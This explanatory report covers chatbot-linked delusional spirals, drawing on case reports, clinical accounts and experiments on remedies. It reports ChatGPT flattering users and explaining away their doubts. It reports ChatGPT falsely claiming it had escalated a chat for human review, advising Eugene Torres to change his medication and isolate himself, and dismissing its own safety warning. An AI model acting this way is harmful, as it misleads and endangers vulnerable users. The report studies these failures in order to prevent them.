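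If the record is complete enough, as it might be in the physics case, researchers could find the chatbot's wrong explanation and the first message in which the user built on it. They could then replay the conversation from that point if the same model was still available.

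## Case reports and clinical accounts

Journalists, lawyers and psychiatrists have described a few delusional spirals in enough detail that readers can follow who said what and in what order. In two well-known cases from May 2025, men who had been using ChatGPT for everyday tasks came to believe something extraordinary.

### Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery

Allan Brooks, the founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for tasks such as emails and recipes. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that put the world's encryption at risk. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from his lawsuit against OpenAI, is the fullest record and quotes the chats. His lawyers chose excerpts that support their case, so they may have left out passages in which Brooks pushed the theory himself.

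The conversation began with a correct answer to a question about pi. The table lists some of the later exchanges in the order they appear in the complaint.

| Date | Brooks | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May | Called current mathematical methods "a 2D approach to a 4D world" | Called the remark "incredibly insightful" |
| May | Asked whether "our temporal math theory" solved many mysteries | Replied that it might, if even partly right, offer a new layer of mathematics |
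| May | Asked for an honest opinion on whether he sounded delusional | Replied "Not even remotely crazy" and explained that such questions make people uncomfortable |
| 13 May | Asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-play | Denied it and cited his code and late nights as proof |
| 19 May | Reported that his brother thought he was manic | Replied that his brother had not seen the whole process |
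| Undated | Worried that the organisations he had warned did not reply | Blamed the seriousness of the discovery and called surveillance of him "now probable" |

In the theory, numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time. In the complaint, this idea is Brooks's own, but the claim that the theory could crack industry-standard encryption comes from ChatGPT. That claim is the best candidate for a first error because it turned a vague idea into a specific and alarming statement.

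Smaller contributions are harder to attribute to either Brooks or ChatGPT. According to the complaint, ChatGPT came up with the theory's name, "chronoarithmics", but Futurism reports that Brooks asked for help with a name and the two settled on one.

Brooks suspected that ChatGPT was flattering him. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarise the case for a psychiatry podcast, quote him asking, "You're not just hyping me up, right". His lawyers say he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. In the published excerpts, however, Brooks rarely gives reasons for believing the theory. ChatGPT explained his doubts away, and he accepted its explanations.

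In the reply of 13 May, for example, ChatGPT stated that Brooks had already cracked 1024-bit encryption keys, although the complaint mentions no evidence beyond simulations that ChatGPT had reported as successful. The reply then described his struggle with the code and concluded that "that fight proves it's real", but hard work on a program is not evidence that it does what its author hopes.

On 19 May, ChatGPT went further and counted Brooks's requests for peer review and expert opinion as signs that he was not delusional, which turned his attempts to test the belief into arguments for it.

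*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full chats, which ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Adler took one conversation with over 200 messages from ChatGPT and ran OpenAI's own tools for detecting problematic replies on it. The tools flagged 83 per cent of the messages for over-validation and 86 per cent for unwavering agreement. The rates varied between conversations, so these figures may not be typical of the whole record.

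### How Brooks's belief ended

With ChatGPT's help, Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other organisations. When they did not answer, he became afraid to trust the people around him and described his discoveries to another chatbot, Google's Gemini. It put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks was stunned, asked Gemini and other chatbots for more feedback, and stopped believing in the discoveries.

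Gemini's verdict was a check from outside the conversation, but the complaint does not mention Gemini running any code or working through the mathematics. Its main advantage may have been that it had only Brooks's description, without the chat history. ChatGPT's replies depended on weeks of text that treated the discovery as real, and its memory feature could carry details into new chats. Gemini was also a different model, and the unanswered emails may already have weakened Brooks's confidence, so we cannot tell from this case which of these factors mattered most.

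His brother's opinion was also an outside check, and it failed. Brooks reported it to ChatGPT, which gave him reasons to dismiss it. Five days later, on 24 May, ChatGPT was already telling him that the discovery had never been real. Outside evidence may help little if the user asks the same chatbot to interpret it. Yet when Brooks began to doubt the discovery and confronted ChatGPT, it defended the discovery at first, but he did not return to his belief.

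After a long exchange, ChatGPT wrote that "it became a feedback loop, and I didn't break it when I should have." This could reflect insight into what had gone wrong, but the model's tendency to agree with its user could explain it equally well, because the context now contained Brooks's accusations.

During this period, ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which was certainly false. Adler found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, and the company confirmed that it had not.

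OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design* quotes a statement in which the company called the situation heartbreaking and promised to review the court filings.

### Eugene Torres's false universe

The case of Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, is less well documented. Most published accounts summarise a single *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

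Torres first used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion controlled by an outside intelligence. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within.

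Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, points out that Torres raised the simulation idea himself. But Torres seems to have raised only a general theory, and it was ChatGPT that claimed he personally was a special soul in a false world. If Torres asked out of curiosity, ChatGPT made the first error. If he already suspected that his own world was false, as Gruber assumes, ChatGPT was sycophantically endorsing his belief. The exact wording of his first questions would help to settle which was the case.

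Torres then asked how to escape, taking the false universe for granted. He also described his medication and daily routine, which gave ChatGPT details it could use in its reply. ChatGPT responded with dangerous advice about his medication and told him to have "minimal interaction" with other people. He followed both instructions.

In this part of the case, a user's message made a model's errors more specific and more harmful. Torres gives no reason in the published excerpts why the claim might be true, so it is unclear whether he rationalised it. But he thought of ChatGPT as a search engine with access to a vast library, and did not know that it could flatter users or invent things. Like Garfinkel's students, he assumed his source was competent.

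Torres also claims that a message advising him to seek mental health help appeared less than a week into the episode and quickly vanished. Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT explained the message away. If so, the chatbot negated its own useful warning. Torres eventually became suspicious and confronted ChatGPT.

Some dispute that the user must have started such a conversation. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, who relied on ChatGPT for her writing projects. She says that she never asked it for role-play or stories about past lives, and that whenever she asked if its claims were real, it replied that they were. But she believes in past lives and could have mentioned them earlier without asking for anything. Only her complete chat history could show whether she did.

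### Reports from clinicians

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report a single patient with new-onset psychosis associated with chatbot use. They published the case because media reports had left it unclear whether chatbots were inducing psychosis or worsening an existing disorder. A psychiatrist, unlike a journalist, can examine a patient and take a medical history. "New-onset" describes when an illness began, so the label alone does not establish that the chatbot caused it.

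Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, says he has treated at least 25 people for AI-related psychosis. According to National Geographic's *What is AI-induced psychosis?*, he attributes the cases to a combination of factors, including lack of sleep, drug use and chatbots.

These factors are hard to separate because one may lead to another. Brooks spent more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT and was barely sleeping. If a chatbot keeps someone awake and the lack of sleep makes them ill, the chatbot has indirectly contributed to the illness. A study that compared only people who slept equally badly would miss that contribution.

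Broader surveys have to rely on similar material. A Psychiatric Times review of chatbot harms (2025) was based on a search of academic databases, news media and technology journalism published between November 2024 and July 2025. The review described its findings as "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored such harms systematically.

### The amplification spiral

Psychiatrists at King's College London and a German university have proposed an explanation called the *amplification spiral*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, describes the three features of chatbots that it combines:

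- linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot mirrors the user's way of speaking;
- highly personalised content;
- sycophancy.

People tend to feel close to someone who talks as they do, so mirroring can build trust. Personalised replies can make the chatbot seem to share the user's ideas as well as their vocabulary. Sycophancy then removes the contradiction that might have made the user reconsider. The psychiatrists argue that together these features let a chatbot help construct a delusion instead of merely receiving it.

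The Brooks case seems to fit this framework. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT copied his writing style and drew on stored memories of earlier chats. In the published replies, ChatGPT consistently agrees with him. But a framework developed from such cases will usually fit them, so the case is weak evidence for it.

In the two-line illustration of the loop, mirroring and personalisation would mainly raise *a* (the user's side), while sycophancy would raise *b* (the chatbot's side). Together, these changes could push the product *ab* above 1 even if neither would be enough alone. This is one way to express the psychiatrists' claim that the combination matters, although their account, as Harrison Dupré reports it, is not mathematical.

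Because all three features are measurable, researchers could test the claim by building eight versions of a chatbot, one for each combination of features switched on or off, and randomly assigning people to them. If the features amplify each other, the version with all three should change beliefs by more than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers would need to use safe topics, because it would be unethical to try to induce a delusion.

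The American Psychiatric Association's *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* similarly lists mirroring, flattery and persistent memory, which can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. Both accounts focus on what the chatbot contributes, whereas bidirectional belief amplification also includes the user's biases. Neither account requires the chatbot to make the first error. In the amplification spiral, the chatbot would mirror and develop a user's rationalisation as it does other personal material.

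### Cause, worsening or theme

Clinicians and commentators disagree about what chatbots contribute to a delusion. To compare their views, let *S*₁ be how severe a person's delusion becomes when they use a chatbot, and *S*₀ how severe it would have become otherwise:

- the chatbot caused the delusion if *S*₀ = 0 and *S*₁ > 0;
- it worsened the delusion if *S*₁ > *S*₀ > 0;
- it supplied only the theme if *S*₁ = *S*₀ > 0 and the content was different.

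A case report can describe *S*₁, but reporters and clinicians have to infer *S*₀ from the person's history because it concerns what would have happened under different circumstances.

Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied delusional spirals in chat logs, told National Geographic that language models "precipitate" these episodes and do not merely channel existing psychotic thoughts. He considers their personalisation and immediacy different in kind from those of earlier technology. Brooks's history fits this view, since he had no previous mental illness and had used ChatGPT for nearly two years without trouble.

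Some chatbot users will have a first episode of psychosis by coincidence. If one person in 10,000 had a first episode each year for unrelated reasons, a service with 800 million users would have about 80,000 such cases a year.

Brooks's earlier use of ChatGPT is also an imperfect comparison. His lawyers blame changes made in April 2025, when OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and released the sycophantic update that it later withdrew. But Brooks's topics changed too, from emails and recipes to his own mathematical theories.

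How Brooks's belief ended is more informative. The diagnostic definition of a delusion requires that it persist despite contrary evidence, but Brooks gave up his belief after other chatbots contradicted it. A belief that fades when its source loses credibility probably depended on that source. This favours the first reading in his case, although he had kept believing when his brother objected.

Gruber prefers the second reading for Torres. He argues, fairly, that Hill's article shows ChatGPT feeding delusions but offers no evidence that it caused them. His claim that Torres was already unwell is weaker, because it relies on Torres's prescriptions, which included sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug. Neither implies psychosis, and both Torres and his mother deny any history of illness that might cause a break with reality.

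The evidence of earlier illness is much stronger for Alex Taylor, whose case ended in his death. Nolan reports that Taylor had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, and came to believe he had made contact with a conscious being in OpenAI's software. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him, and its safety filters responded only later. The chatbot could not have caused his underlying illness, but it may have made this episode worse.

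A psychiatrist in Michigan Medicine's *AI and Mental Health* suggests that people who discuss paranoid ideas only with a chatbot may get into deeper trouble than they would have without it, because nobody else knows what they are thinking.

Supporters of the third reading can point out that people have long built delusions around the technology of their time, such as radio and television. However, a radio programme, unlike a chatbot's replies, does not change in response to what its listener believes.

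Similar beliefs in different users do not show that a chatbot introduced them. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto who, like Torres, came to believe that he was living in a simulation, and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. Both men could have got the idea from ChatGPT or from *The Matrix*.

Case reports are even less useful for estimating how common these episodes are, because they mostly involve people who became ill, sued or spoke to a journalist. Someone who received the same flattering reply and dismissed it would not appear in them. Nolan mentions at least 17 reported delusional spirals, but that number depends on how many people came forward.

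AI companies have better data, but Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that they are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to the most serious outcomes, including deaths, is uncertain and that nobody has established a direct causal link.

In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, Sakata recommends that clinicians ask patients about AI use as they would about alcohol or sleep, both of which can affect psychosis. If clinicians asked every patient and recorded the dates, researchers could see whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms. They could also compare these patients with heavy users who stayed well.

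## Tests of remedies

A remedy for the feedback loop could help users doubt an odd output, make it easier for them to correct the model, or change how the model responds to a mistaken explanation. Researchers have tested most of the remedies for users on people, but the evidence on changes to the model comes mainly from tests without real users.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
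| Explanations, sources, visible contradictions | User's acceptance of an error | People |
| Showing how a system works | User's acceptance of an error | People, with a simple mood meter |
| Warning labels | User's trust in the chatbot | People |
| Tools for giving feedback | User's corrections | People |
| Starting a new chat | Model's context | Models |
| Removing or flagging an error | Model's context | Models |
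| Asking the user for evidence | Model's response to a rationalisation | Apparently untested |
| Training against sycophancy | Model's response to a rationalisation | Models |
| Monitoring long conversations | The whole loop | Apparently untested |

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers let people open the links but told them not to search the internet themselves.

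| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Wanted to ask a follow-up after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

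Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. They also more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, and a user who asks nothing further is unlikely to discover the error. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. Some of this difference may arise because careful people open more links. Theta's sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike many of the sources chatbots cite.

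Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it did not. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions could explain part of the gap.

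Seven in ten people shown a contradiction still gave the wrong answer. Some may not have compared the figures, and others may have rationalised the contradiction by finding a way to reconcile them. The researchers recorded whether people agreed, but not how they made sense of the contradiction. They suggest that software could highlight such inconsistencies. In the Ontario example, it could show the Ontario rows next to the remark that March excludes Ontario.

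In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine. The participants tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Questioning the same chatbot therefore seems to be a weak check. Sources helped more. One person accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they learned from the sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

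### Showing how a system works

The explanations in that experiment were arguments for an answer and did not necessarily describe how the model had produced it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested the effect of showing people how a system actually works. Their mood meter was like the random one in *Dice in the Black Box*, except that it worked, though imperfectly. It rated a text by adding up the emotional associations of individual words.

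Forty-one people wrote about an emotional experience. One group saw only the overall reading, while the other also saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed its contribution. Afterwards, everyone rated the meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. They also rated how positive their text was and how positive the meter had judged it to be. The gap between these two ratings, *V*, measures how far the meter violated a person's expectations. A regression gave

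perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74*V* − 1.41*T* + 1.06*VT*,

where *T* is 1 for people who saw the highlighting and 0 for the others.

When the meter matched a person's own view (*V* = 0), highlighting lowered the predicted rating from 7.0 to 5.6. When the meter was three points off, highlighting raised it from 1.8 to 3.5. The predicted ratings with and without highlighting are equal at a gap of about 1.3 points, though this figure is uncertain because there were so few participants.

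Comments from this study and an earlier one with 12 students suggest why. People who already thought the meter worked noticed individual mistakes, such as a positive score for "thrilled" in "I was not thrilled", while those who thought it had failed could now see the reason. One student, who had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy, explained after seeing the highlighting that it had scored a passage about a best friend's arrest wrongly because "best friend" sounded positive.

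That explanation was probably correct, so it was not a rationalisation in the sense used here, but it made an output that the student considered wrong seem more reasonable. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter account of the 41-person test, recommends that systems show their workings only when they have violated a user's expectations. This could preserve trust in a generally useful system, but it could be a mistake where the feedback loop is concerned, because a violated expectation is often the user's only sign that something is wrong.

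### Warning people about sycophancy

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that their chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled less often. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat that person's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

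One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, not a human. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw this warning plus a statement that such behaviour harms people's relationships and wellbeing.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot slightly less, consider it slightly less objective and feel slightly less inclined to use it again, with effects of at most 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

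The result does not rule out a small benefit. The confidence intervals for the two warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, and the researchers had set 0.15 before the study as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. There is stronger evidence that people can become more suspicious of a chatbot without becoming much less certain of what it has told them.

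Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. The warnings did not reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared for them, and sycophancy may influence people through that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it has influenced them. The simulation of an informed user included neither that feeling nor that doubt.

The warnings were about agreement, but the feedback loop starts with an error. A banner saying that the chatbot may make mistakes would be closer to the Ontario case. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether such banners have the same weakness but did not test one.

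### Helping users correct the model

Suspecting an error helps little unless the user then corrects the chatbot well. *Feedback by Design* began with interviews of 16 chatbot users and found that the users' failures and the chatbot's failures made each other worse. When a chatbot drifted from the task, people often gave up or started again without explaining what had gone wrong. When it did not ask what they meant, they sent vague replies or repeated the request, which gave it little new information. One person said that after two or three corrections the chatbot began to rework its own earlier answers instead of trying something new.

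The study also cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4 per cent contained any feedback.

To break this cycle, the researchers built FeedbackGPT, a chat page with extra tools. Users could comment on particular passages, return to an earlier point in the conversation and compare two answers side by side. They could also ask how the model had interpreted their instructions. If they found it hard to explain a problem, they could open a "huddle", in which the model asked short questions to clarify what they wanted. FeedbackGPT used GPT-4o, which the researchers did not retrain.

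Twenty people completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback that specified what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% (not significant) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the result, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 (not significant) |

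People gave more specific feedback with FeedbackGPT than with ChatGPT, but they did not rate the finished text significantly higher. Nine of the 20 felt that they still bore the burden of giving the right feedback. The model presented unverifiable information in 54 per cent of its turns with ChatGPT and 48 per cent with FeedbackGPT, which was not a significant difference. The researchers argue from this similarity that the comparison was fair, but it also means that better feedback did not measurably reduce this kind of failure. A study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate improvement.

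None of the measures records whether the feedback was true. The reply "Ontario reports a month late, so add its sales to the April forecast" would score well on all three because it refers to the goal, specifies a change and is clearly worded, but it is the rationalisation that makes the forecast wrong. Tools like these could therefore strengthen the loop by helping users express a mistaken explanation more precisely. To address this, they would also need to help users check their claims.

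### Changing what the model reads

Other remedies change the context. Deleting only the model's false remark leaves the user's rationalisation in place, where it can still affect the size of the model's later error. Starting a new chat removes both, unless the user or the software's memory brings either back.

Several people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* already used new chats as a remedy for conversations that had gone badly. In the paper's test, two participants restarted while using ChatGPT and none did while using FeedbackGPT. The researchers count a restart as a failure, because the user loses the shared context and gives no corrective feedback. But when a user's rationalisations have been reinforcing the model's errors, losing that context could be the main benefit of restarting.

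Starting again has had mixed results with models. The chemistry model described earlier often did better on a fresh attempt, but a new chat corrected none of the persistent errors in Tran's experiment. Starting again seems to help when the model was following its own earlier text and could otherwise have given the right answer, but it does not supply missing knowledge.

Starting a new chat also doesn't remove an error that the user repeats in the first message. If the analyst opens by writing that Ontario reports a month late, the new chat contains the mistake but not the model's earlier remark that led to it. The mistake then looks like the user's own belief, and the model has even less chance of tracing it to its source.

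Removing an error is more precise than starting a new conversation because it keeps the rest of the exchange. ChatGPT users can do something similar by editing an earlier message, which removes the replies that followed. FeedbackGPT's undo button serves the same purpose, but the study did not measure its effect separately.

A model can still copy an error after it has been flagged, because the error stays in the context. The small models in *Feedback That Backfires* did this despite an error message. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that accurate comments describing what was wrong did help models repair errors. A useful flag therefore probably has to identify the mistake and, if possible, give the correct information. For example, "The March total includes Ontario; see the Ontario rows" should work better than "That was wrong".

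Deleting or flagging an error requires someone to recognise it. A user who has explained the error away has no reason to delete or flag it, so these methods are more useful for repairing a conversation than for preventing the loop.

### Asking for evidence

A model could interrupt the loop earlier by asking how the user knows an explanation is true. When the analyst suggests late reporting, the model could ask whether the company has a reporting schedule, or check the file for Ontario's March sales before using the suggestion in a forecast.

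A model may need to ask the user questions because it "has no idea which parts of a prompt are wrong", as Myra Cheng, who studies sycophancy at Stanford, says in Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. This is most obviously true of private facts, such as what a friend intended or when a branch office sends its figures. The model should not need to ask about the Ontario error, because it has the evidence in its context.

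Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a similar interview style in which the model asks questions that help people reason through a situation instead of immediately validating their view. The questions in FeedbackGPT's huddle were about what users wanted, not whether their claims were true.

A test could give the same rationalisation to two versions of a model, one that uses it immediately and one that first asks for evidence. The test would need real users, because some might respond to the request by checking their claim, while others might offer a second rationalisation, which would add another unsupported claim to the context.

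### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers can also train models to agree less readily. OpenAI's account of its failed GPT-4o update shows how an update can accidentally undo such training. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

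Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It says this change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users' feedback contributed to the failure at two points. OpenAI believes that the reward based on users' ratings, combined with other changes in training, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial alone. Before release, the company gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

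The same preference could therefore make the model more sycophantic and make the result look like an improvement. A separate test for sycophancy might have exposed the problem, but OpenAI had none in its release process. It promised to add one and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but a user in a delusional spiral can remain satisfied for weeks.

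Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public commitment to "rigorous measurement" and concludes that the company released the update prematurely.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant advances in reducing sycophancy. According to Hindustan Times, the company reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5.

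These figures come from the developer and depend on which prompts it chose and what it counted as sycophantic. A model that gives fewer flattering replies on one test can still yield to an argument on another, as GPT-5 did in the debates run by Geng and colleagues.

OpenAI later updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. It also introduces a test for emotional reliance. Language models graded the replies in these evaluations, so the results show how the chatbot's output changed but not whether users held fewer false beliefs.

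Most of the claims about 2026 models also come from the companies. Anthropic examined a million conversations with Claude from March and April and found sycophancy most often when people wanted relationship advice. Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic used these findings in training and reported that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and that Opus 4.8 had a lower rate still. On *DelusionEval*, however, Opus 4.7 did little better than Grok 4.20 on the most common kind of sycophancy, so an improvement on relationship advice may not extend to other subjects.

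Google says in *An update on our mental health work* that it has trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". According to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Mental Health Tools to Gemini Chatbot After Lawsuit* (2026), Google made the statement on 7 April 2026 and gave no further details of the training. A month earlier, the family of a man who died in Florida had sued the company over his use of Gemini.

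Google's stated aim is close to what a remedy for the loop requires, but it appears under the heading of acute mental health situations, so it does not show how Gemini would treat an ordinary, plausible explanation such as late reporting. A model must also recognise that a belief is false before it can decline to reinforce it.

None of these company figures isolates the feedback loop. To isolate it, developers would have to run the comparison of bare and justified errors both before and after the training.

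### The cost of challenging users

Most of users' explanations are probably true. A model that challenges them too often will waste time and may replace correct information with its own mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations are true, and a model challenges 80 per cent of the false ones and 20 per cent of the true ones. It will challenge 8 false explanations and 18 true ones, so more than two thirds of its challenges will be mistaken.

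The harm from challenging a user's explanation depends on how the model does it. A user whose explanation is true can supply evidence if asked and continue, but may lose useful help or abandon a correct belief if the model rejects the explanation. It therefore makes sense for a model to check its own data first, ask the user when it cannot check, and contradict the user only when it has evidence.

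Remedies for users have a similar drawback. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, removing explanations from answers without sources would have reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 5 percentage points, but also agreement with right answers by 11. Adding sources avoided this trade-off, at least when they were accurate.

Users may also prefer the more agreeable model. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 and described them as "a sycophantic friend" and "a polite professional" respectively. Its evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5 in 43 per cent, and rated them equal in 9 per cent. The preference was slight, and the models differ in more than sycophancy, but the result still gives companies a reason to hesitate before adopting remedies. So does the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that honest warnings made people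 less willing to return.

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hindustan Times that companies will keep designing chatbots to hold people's attention as long as their business depends on it. The features she meant include agreement, first-person language and follow-up questions. The last of these complicates the proposal that models should ask more questions, because a question can keep a user talking without prompting them to check a belief.

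### Monitoring and regulation

Software could monitor conversations for delusional spirals and intervene before the user's belief becomes firm. Some of the necessary tools exist, including the OpenAI tools that Steven Adler ran on one of Allan Brooks's conversations. But Adler ran them after the conversation, so his analysis does not show that an alert at the time would have helped Brooks.

False alarms would be a serious problem for a monitor because severe cases are rare. Sharma and colleagues estimated that about 76 in 100,000 Claude conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. If a monitor caught all 76 but also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 13 for every real case. Waiting for repeated signs over many messages could reduce false alarms but would delay intervention. The monitor would also have to analyse private conversations.

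An alert must reach the user in a form the chatbot cannot easily explain away. Eugene Torres recalled a message advising him to seek help, but ChatGPT reportedly dismissed it. Pausing the conversation, suggesting a new chat without saved memories, or involving another person might work better. Researchers could compare these responses on ordinary tasks where errors are harmless before companies rely on them in a crisis.

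Ibrahim and colleagues write that recent legislative proposals have focused on labels with a plain statement that the user is talking to an AI. They cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on features of AI companions that are unsafe for minors. This label had no detectable effect in their experiment, though it may still serve other purposes, such as preventing deception about who is replying.

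Both bills concern AI companions, whereas Brooks and Torres were adults who had used a general assistant for everyday tasks. A requirement to test for sycophancy before each release would cover more of these cases and address the gap that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025. The tests would also have to include long conversations in which the model makes the first error and the user defends it, in order to cover the feedback loop.
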